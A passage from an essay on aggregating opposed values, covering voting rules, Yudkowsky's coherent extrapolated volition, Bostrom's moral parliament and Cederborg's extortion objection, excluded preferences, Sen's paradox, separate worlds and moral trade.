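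*Instant runoff* voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. In this case it eliminates z, whose two votes go to y, and y wins. With four opposed pairs instead of two, the first choices are 6 for x, 3 for y and 4 for z. The rule then eliminates y, and x wins, although a majority of seven to six still prefers y to x.

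Ding and colleagues describe a possible American election that goes wrong in a similar way. The voters rank a Democrat (D), a moderate Republican (M) and a more extreme Republican (R) as follows.

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37% | D, M, R |
| 3% | D, R, M |
| 32% | R, M, D |
| 28% | M, R, D |

Instant runoff eliminates the moderate and elects the extreme Republican. But the 32% who rank the candidates R, M, D have exactly the opposite ranking to voters in the largest group. If we cancel each of them against one voter in that group, 36% of the electorate remains, and the moderate is the first choice of more than three-quarters of those voters. She would also beat either rival head to head.

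*Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari 1999) gives a general theory of these effects. Any collection of ballots over three options splits into four parts. On one part, all the usual voting rules agree. Another produces majority cycles but has no effect on rules that give points for position. A third, made of pairs of reversed rankings, changes the results of every points system except the Borda count but doesn't affect the outcome of any head-to-head contest. The last part produces ties under all of these rules. Adding reversed pairs of ballots therefore can't create or remove a majority cycle.

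Saari also constructed an election in which every voter can be paired with another who ranks the candidates in reverse order. Five voters rank the candidates A, C, B and five rank them B, C, A. Three more rank them A, B, C and three rank them C, B, A. The candidates tie in every head-to-head contest and in the Borda count, but in a plurality election A gets eight votes, B five and C three. If all sixteen voters reversed their rankings, the plurality result would be the same. Saari took this as an argument for the Borda count, though defenders of majority voting dispute his wider case against it.

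One could object that opposite rankings shouldn't cancel completely. Ding and colleagues mention the view that two opposite rankings of three options should count in favour of the middle option, because the other two divide people more.

The judges show when this view is right. Anna and Carla cast exactly reversed ballots, and so do Anna and Paula. Anna and Carla's ballots should give five years no extra credit, because it is worth 1 to them in total, the same as either extreme. Anna and Paula's ballots should give it extra credit, because it is worth 1.4 to them. Two other judges might have the same rankings as Anna and Paula but both value five years at 0.2. Both would then prefer a coin toss between the extremes, and five years should count for less. A ballot that shows only an order can't distinguish these cases, so the Borda count's treatment of reversed pairs is correct for exact opposites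 but a guess for everybody else.

### One opposed pair, or half the population

Suppose Anna and Carla live in a town of 1,000 people, and everyone except Carla wants a flood barrier. Carla's values are the exact opposite of Anna's, so she wants the town to flood. If we add up the residents' preferences, and all are equally strong and count equally, Anna's and Carla's cancel out and the other 998 decide the outcome. In a majority vote, the barrier wins 999 to 1.

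Under a rule of unanimity, the town can't build the barrier, because Carla alone could block it. She and Anna together block every proposal that either of them cares about, because whatever one likes the other opposes. Nash's rule, extended to the whole town, has the same result. The town could make only changes that neither of them cares about.

Under a unanimity rule, one such pair among eight billion people would stop Yudkowsky's machine from doing almost anything. His remark that opposite wishes cancel suggests something closer to a sum, but in a sum a single person with strong enough feelings can outweigh everyone else. If Carla wanted the flood 2,000 times as much as each of her neighbours wanted to stay dry, the total would favour the flood. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar objection to utilitarianism in 1974 with his "utility monster", a creature that gets far more out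 of whatever it consumes than other people lose by giving it up. Rescaling everyone's preferences to the same range would stop Carla from doing this, but would also ignore any real differences in how much people care.

In the model of arrows, a weak shared value can largely determine the sum. If eight billion arrows of length 1 pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and their sum would typically be about 90,000 long (the square root of eight billion). Suppose everyone also cared about the survival of humanity, which added a part to each arrow a quarter as long as the rest, and each arrow were then shrunk back to length 1. The shared parts would add up to almost two billion, so the sum would point almost exactly at survival, although no individual cares about it most. Real disagreements aren't random, though, and the arrows of people who take the same side on an issue also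 add up.

Opposed values have the largest effect when the population falls into two camps. If half the population holds values exactly opposite to the other half's, a sum with equal weights comes to zero and every vote is tied. If the split is 51 to 49, the larger camp gets everything it wants, whether the decision is made by sum or by majority vote. If two people in every hundred then moved from the larger camp to the smaller, the other camp would get everything instead.

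The result changes if the camps share even a minor value. Suppose each person gives a weight of 1 to a cause, for or against, and a weight of 0.05 to safer roads. With a 50–50 split, the weights on the cause cancel and the sum depends only on the roads. With a 51–49 split, the cause has a net weight of 0.02 per person (0.51 − 0.49), which is less than 0.05. Safer roads outweigh the cause until the larger camp reaches 52.5%.

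If the town votes on whether to advance the cause by one unit or improve the roads by one unit, each person votes according to the cause and the 51% win, even though the sum favours the roads. But if the roads can improve without any change to the cause, everybody supports the improvement, and every rule in this section allows it. If the two camps' values were exact opposites, no proposal would have everybody's support.

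Camps that hate each other are a special case, because their members may not disagree about any cause. Yudkowsky hoped that the hatreds of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast would cancel out. Suppose two groups of equal size each give their own welfare a weight of 1 and the other group's welfare a weight of −h. If we write A and B for the welfare of the two groups, the sum of their utilities is

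(A − hB) + (B − hA) = (1 − h)(A + B)

So each group's hatred offsets some or all of the other group's concern for itself. If h is 0.5, the sum still rises with each group's welfare, but only half as fast as it would without the hatred. If h is 1, the groups' values are exact opposites and the sum is zero.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that combined preferences may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. That happens here if h is greater than 1. If h is 1.5, each group prefers a policy that takes one unit of welfare from both, because it loses 1 and gains 1.5 from the other's loss. The groups are then not exact opposites, since both want everyone to lose welfare. The policy is a Pareto improvement in terms of their preferences, would win any vote unanimously, and would be favoured by both the sum and Nash's rule.

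## Ways of deciding for a group that contains opposed values

When two groups hate each other enough, voting, adding up everyone's preferences and Nash's bargaining rule can all favour a policy that hurts everyone. A group could instead act only where its members agree, or have them bargain in an imaginary parliament. It could also ignore some of their preferences, let people live apart, or let them trade.

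### Acting only where people agree

In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky wanted the machine to look for strong agreement, and no strong disagreement, among many people's extrapolated wishes. A wish would count for more if the person felt it strongly or had a settled philosophy behind it, and for less if it was muddled or hard to predict. A weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%.

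Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to need wide agreement to steer humanity into one specific future, but much less to rule one out. He considered a case with an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

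This helps minorities who want to prevent something. Arbital's example is people who care about animals. In a world with such a machine, most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

When opposite wishes cancel out and the AI does nothing, one side usually still benefits. If Max, a sadist, wants to hurt his neighbour Nora against her wishes and nobody intervenes, the outcome depends on which of them is stronger. Yudkowsky's preference for blocking outcomes helps Nora, because under his proposal it takes little agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures, such as those in which Max tortures her.

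A rule that demands wide agreement before steering a society towards a specific future helps less when cruelty is already normal. In a slave-owning society, almost every likely future includes slavery, so abolition requires that kind of steering, and the rule protects the owners.

People who don't exist yet have no say. If most people turned out not to be nice, as Yudkowsky feared they might, they could let anyone use a computer for anything, including creating and torturing conscious beings. This wouldn't harm any of the people whose wishes the machine took into account, so only those who cared about fairness would object.

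As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. But such a judge could also veto moral progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to them.

Before the essay was finished, he had stopped treating his rule about agreement as part of the starting procedure. He feared that if every change needed a compromise, people could never agree to replace a bad rule for making compromises. He thought his rule about agreement might still suit a society that chose it.

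*Moral uncertainty and public justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2021) describes a related view about governments. Political philosophers called public reason liberals think the state may act only if it can justify what it does to all reasonable people. This gives fewer people a veto than a unanimity rule does. If Carla wants her town to flood, and that makes her unreasonable, the town can build its barrier. But it then disregards her values, and it needs some way to decide whose values to disregard.

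### A parliament that bargains as if by lot

In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested a different procedure, for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and then vote. Someone who thinks egoism is 90% likely to be right and utilitarianism 10% would live mostly for himself, but might donate part of his income to preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up everything else to get that.

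In an ordinary vote, a 90% majority would have no reason to concede anything to the other 10%. Bostrom therefore has the delegates in his parliament bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The majority makes concessions because it thinks it might lose. The option with the most votes actually wins, so the outcome isn't left to chance.

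Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the idea with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of the hundred delegates in her parliament, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, 10 count all animals, and 20 think that eating pork is always forbidden. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry. Few delegates would put it first, but none strongly objects to it, and delegates who strongly object to another dish have a reason to bargain for votes against that dish.

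They also argue that the parliament resists fanaticism. If we simply add up the values that the theories assign, a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person can dominate, even if Kira thinks it almost certainly false. In the parliament, a theory doesn't get more delegates because more is at stake under it.

Arbital describes a version for humankind in which each person has a delegate. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg objected that this procedure gives extra power to people who want to hurt others. He imagined a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. A reviewer of the essay suggested that the same problem would arise in a group of five people if one were a sadist.

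Suppose the five must choose whether the four who aren't cruel suffer no harm, some harm or great harm. The last column shows how a cruel person would rate the options if his values were the exact opposite of the four's.

| | Each of the four | The cruel person | An exact opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some harm | −10 | 30 | 10 |
| Great harm | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| A one-in-five chance of great harm | −20 | 20 | 20 |

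If nobody makes a deal, the four vote for no harm and the cruel person votes for great harm. The delegates all believe that his vote gives great harm a one-in-five chance. The four rate that gamble at −20 and the certainty of some harm at −10, while the cruel person rates them at 20 and 30. All five therefore prefer some harm to the gamble, so they vote for it and it wins.

If the five had voted without the imaginary lottery, the option of no harm would have won four to one. The four accept the deal only because they fear something the parliament would never have done. A compromise can therefore be bad for most people even if everyone prefers it to the alternative they expect.

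The deal also depends on the cruel person's values not being the exact opposite of the four's. An exact opposite would rate some harm at only 10, less than the 20 he expects from the gamble, so he would refuse the deal and vote for great harm. The four would vote for no harm and win, which is better for them than the deal they would make with someone willing to compromise. But if the parliament really drew lots, they would face a one-in-five chance of great harm.

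Cederborg later pointed out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) that a person can demand more if he wants to do more harm. Suppose great harm were worth −1,000 to the four and 1,000 to the cruel person. The four would then accept anything better than −200 to avoid the gamble, including many things far worse than the harm they agreed to before.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital article accepting the objection. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. That is worse than nothing, so the 99% would let the 1% use all the world's resources as they liked in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who failed to see this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliable enough to carry out his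 proposal.

A lone fanatic among eight billion people is in a weaker position. His vote seems to carry a one-in-eight-billion chance, so the others would accept a loss of 10 only if the harm he wanted were worse than −80 billion. Cederborg thinks a powerful enough machine could devise something that bad. For each heretic, it might create a million billion minds that the heretic cares about deeply, and torture them all.

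But it isn't clear that people's preferences work like this. People cross the road to buy a newspaper, even though the risk of dying is far greater than one in eight billion. If the limit on how bad any outcome can be in someone's eyes is well short of −80 billion, a lone fanatic can extract almost nothing. Eighty million fanatics, the number implied by the 1% guess in the debate about Putin, would be much more dangerous.

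Cederborg accepts that the parliament is more reasonable as a way to handle one person's moral uncertainty, because people who are torn between moral theories rarely believe in one whose delegates would want to hurt another's. But a population of billions is sure to include people who want to hurt each other.

Cederborg also considers two repairs. The first is for the delegates to stop believing in the lottery. The tiny minority then loses its power, but any 51% who agree about everything can do as they please with the other 49%. They could torture them even if they only mildly liked the idea. The second repair lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements. He argues that no option would qualify, because among billions of people, whatever the machine does will make somebody worse off. Even doing nothing fails if we compare people's lives with how they are now, since people grow old and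 fall ill.

One could instead change what happens when the delegates fail to agree. If the fallback were that no one is harmed, the four would have no reason to accept some harm, and the cruel person would get nothing. But whoever chose that fallback would already have decided that the cruel person's wish to hurt people gives him no claim.

### Leaving some preferences out

In 1977 John Harsanyi argued that his weighted sum of people's preferences should exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill between members of a moral community. A hostile person still belongs to the community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't. If we leave that part out, the cruel person has no preference among the three levels of harm, and the group chooses no harm.

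The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguishing people's preferences about what they get themselves (*personal preferences*) from their preferences about what others get (*external preferences*). Suppose a town must build either a swimming pool or a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin thought that counting their preference would give the swimmers' wishes extra weight, just as counting racial prejudice takes weight away from its victims' wishes. Either way, how much a person got would depend partly on how much others liked or respected them.

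Dworkin's objection applies to kindness as well as malice. If nobody's concern for others counted, the wishes of free abolitionists would be irrelevant to a decision about slavery. A decision about how to treat farm animals would depend only on what people wanted for themselves, such as cheap meat.

Cederborg's rule is more selective. It would count a preference about a person only if the preference showed concern for that person's well-being, or if that person approved of counting it. The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics fails both tests, so their delegates can't use it to threaten anyone, but a mother's wish for her son to be healthy still counts.

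This rule favors some value systems over others. Suppose a retributivist thinks a murderer deserves twenty years in prison. Her preference doesn't show concern for the murderer's well-being, and he is unlikely to approve of it. The rule therefore ignores her view about what he deserves, and the critic of retribution wins without having to argue against it. She could still vote for prison to protect the public, because that preference is about other people's safety.

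The rule also depends on what counts as concern. An inquisitor might sincerely believe torture will save a heretic from eternal fire. Extrapolation would resolve this case if he is wrong about hell, but some disagreements about what is good for a person would remain even after everyone knew the facts. A parent might think her adult son would be better off living more modestly, and he might think how he lives is none of her business.

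#### Is the result still what the group wants?

Cederborg argues that a machine can't always both do what a group wants and give each member a real say over preferences about themselves. In Cederborg's example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, but everybody else wants him to stop being that kind of person. They all feel equally strongly, agree about everything else, and have no views about personal freedom. A machine could change Dave without side effects. It would change him if it did what the group wants, but leave him alone if it gave him a real say over preferences about himself. Cederborg thinks everyone has reason to want the second kind of machine.

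A machine that combines some preferences and ignores others is still aggregating preferences, but we can no longer defend its choices by saying that people wanted them. If two groups hate each other and every member of both prefers a harmful policy, a machine that ignores the hatred will add up only their welfare and reject the policy. That seems the right choice because people's lives will go better.

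Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this kind of conflict can arise even if each person controls only one private matter. His example involves a prude, a man he called lascivious, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. At most one of them may read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The other man reads it |
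| The other man | The prude reads it | The other man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than let it corrupt the other man. The other man would also rather the prude read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good. Suppose each man may choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. The prude chooses nobody reading it, and the other man chooses to read it. Together, these choices imply that it is better for the other man to read the book than for the prude to, even though both men would rather the prude read it.

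The result is a cycle like the one in Condorcet's voting paradox. Sen proved that no rule that works for all possible preferences can give at least two people control over one private choice each, always follow unanimous preferences, and avoid such cycles. He took this as a reason to doubt that a group must always follow unanimous preferences.

The two men's values are partly opposed. If the other man ranked the three outcomes in the exact reverse of the prude's order, they would share no preference that could conflict with their private choices. The other man would read the book, which is the outcome the prude ranks last.

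If we ignore preferences about what others read, the other man also gets the book, this time even though both men would rather the prude read it. Someone who defends ignoring these preferences can say that the men lose nothing that matters, because their shared preference comes from each wanting to run the other's life. A critic could reply that the prude's worry about corruption is a moral conviction, and that he would give up something he cares about to act on it.

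In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin compared two ways to keep objectionable preferences from deciding an outcome. An *output filter*, such as a bill of rights, counts every preference but forbids certain results. An *input filter* discards some preferences before counting. Goodin pointed out that people often have preferences they would rather not have, so input filters may not be more disrespectful than output filters, though they seem to be. A man who is ashamed of his envy, for example, might be glad if the group ignored it.

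Yudkowsky relied on the same fact about people. He considered telling the machine to extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred, but he thought this would only build in the programmers' opinion of which feelings are good. If most people wish they hated less, the machine should learn that from them. He refused to include a bill of rights for the same reason, guessing that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. This is a good answer for people who regret their hatred, but it doesn't deal with Gibbard's Caligula, who has no regrets.

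### Separate worlds

Many disputes would disappear if people didn't have to live under the same rules. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and anyone may leave. One village could close its shops on Sundays while the next kept them open.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy took this idea to its limit in *Personal Universes* (2019). He suggested that an advanced AI could give every person a simulated universe that fits their own values. The AI would then have to satisfy only one person in each universe, so nobody would need to combine different people's values.

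Separation works for values that concern only a person's own life. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc gives the example of two colleagues who swap shifts so that the Christian has Christmas off and the Jew has the Sabbath. Neither objects to the other keeping different holy days. But Pelc points out in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) that most moral views also concern how other people live. A vegetarian who objects to animal suffering, for example, wants other people to stop eating meat too.

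A personal universe would raise the same problem for a retributivist as the tropical island. The murderer would live comfortably in his own universe, and nobody would give him what she thinks he deserves. Nozick used the term "imperialistic utopians" for people who are willing to force everyone to live by one pattern, and he didn't expect his framework to satisfy them.

Max the sadist is a harder case, because he won't be satisfied with people he knows can't feel pain, and people who can would be new victims. Suppose he creates 10,000 people who can suffer, and Nora gives each one's torture a weight of 0.001, where 1 is the most that her own universe could be worth to her. The total is 10, so even the best universe for her couldn't make up for the torture in his. The machine could forbid him to create such victims, but it would then be excluding some of his preferences as well as separating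 people.

Yudkowsky considered giving every individual their own wish and rejected it as a starting point, though he thought humanity might choose it later. He argued that a group that decides together can agree to separate, but people whose worlds are already separate have no way to change the rules that separated them. Someone would also have to decide in advance who counts as an individual. A baby's wishes, extrapolated without anyone else's, might not include growing into what we would call an adult.

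### Trading across a disagreement

People who care about how others live can also offer them something in return for living differently. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this *moral trade*. In *Moral Trade* (2015), he imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who gives about $100 a year to the world's poor. Paul gives them 10% of his income and eats meat, because he doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian, and both think the trade makes the world better.

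Unlike Victoria and Paul, the two people in Ord's other main example want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. When a colleague points out that their donations would cancel out, they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support.

The deal can work even if each of them thinks their own side spends money twice as well as the other side. Rebecca would then consider the two campaign donations together equivalent to $500 for her campaign. She gains by trading if $2,000 for Oxfam is worth more to her than that, meaning she values a dollar for Oxfam more than 25 cents for her campaign. Christopher can reason in the same way.

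Ord says that people with diametrically opposed views on one issue can still trade if their views aren't diametrically opposed in some other area. Rebecca and Christopher, for example, both support Oxfam, so they can agree to give their money to it. An exact opposite of Rebecca would also want the money kept away from Oxfam, so she could not make that deal with him.

Pelc thinks political polarisation makes trade harder. In his example, a vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software can trade easily because each cares little about the other's cause. If everyone had one such cause and were indifferent to the rest, trade without obstacles could give them as much of what they wanted as complete agreement would. But when people's views on religion, climate and vaccines all line up with their party, they have fewer causes to exchange.

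Two survey experiments with about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election tested attitudes to moral trade. In the proposed deals, opponents would each give up a donation to their own side and send the money to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to these deals, though fewer people accepted them between supporters and opponents of abortion rights than between Democrats and Republicans. Participants worried most about whether the other person would keep the bargain, and next most about treating beliefs as something to sell.

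People with stronger views were less willing to trade. Pelc had expected this, since someone who cares intensely gives up more by withholding a donation than a typical opponent does. People did not prefer to trade with a committed opponent, although Pelc had expected them to because stopping that person's donation achieves more. Atheists were more willing to trade than believers, and liberals were more willing than conservatives. People were less willing when the survey mentioned that members of Congress trade votes.

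The findings, from an early draft, suggest that few people refuse moral trade on principle. However, the people most opposed to each other were the least willing to trade, so it may be less useful for conflicts between near-opposites. Moral trade has also been difficult in practice. In 2012 the website Repledge offered to match Republican and Democratic donations and send the matched money to charity, but it closed before any trade took place, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

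### Trades and threats

A buyer in a moral trade has to know what would have happened without the trade. Ord calls this *counterfactual trust*. If Victoria donates in exchange for Paul becoming a vegetarian, but he was about to become one anyway, her donation doesn't change what he eats. Receipts and contracts can show whether he eats meat now, but not what he would have eaten without the trade.

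The blog post *Counterfactual Trust* shows how the same problem can turn a trade into extortion. Your neighbour says he will extend his house, which would block your view of the ocean. If he really wants the extension but values it less than you value the view, paying him not to build benefits you both. But he may have thought of the extension only to make you pay, and you can't easily tell.

This problem is worst when people are paid not to be cruel. Suppose Max would enjoy hurting Nora, while a blackmailer doesn't care about her and would find hurting her a slight nuisance. Each asks her for money to leave her alone. If she has a firm policy of never paying, the blackmailer has nothing to gain and leaves her alone, but Max still hurts her. If she pays people like Max, blackmailers have a reason to imitate him.

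A machine that could read minds would detect a blackmailer who was pretending, but it wouldn't solve Cederborg's problem, because his fanatics are sincere. A parliament that rewarded real cruelty would also give people a reason to become crueller, or to raise cruel children, before the bargaining began.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought considered trade on a much larger scale in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubted that most people would come to agree on what makes a future good, but thought trade between people with different values might achieve much of what agreement would. For instance, someone who mainly wants a comfortable life on Earth gives up very little by leaving distant galaxies to people with grand plans for them.

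They also warned that threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates. Someone who wanted more resources could threaten to create whatever another group most hated, even if he had no wish to see it exist. Exact opposites, like Anna and Carla, can't extort anything from each other this way, so the danger comes from people who are indifferent or only partly opposed. Laws against extortion could protect a group from blackmailers by making their threats unprofitable, but the group would also need to be able to stop people like Max by force.
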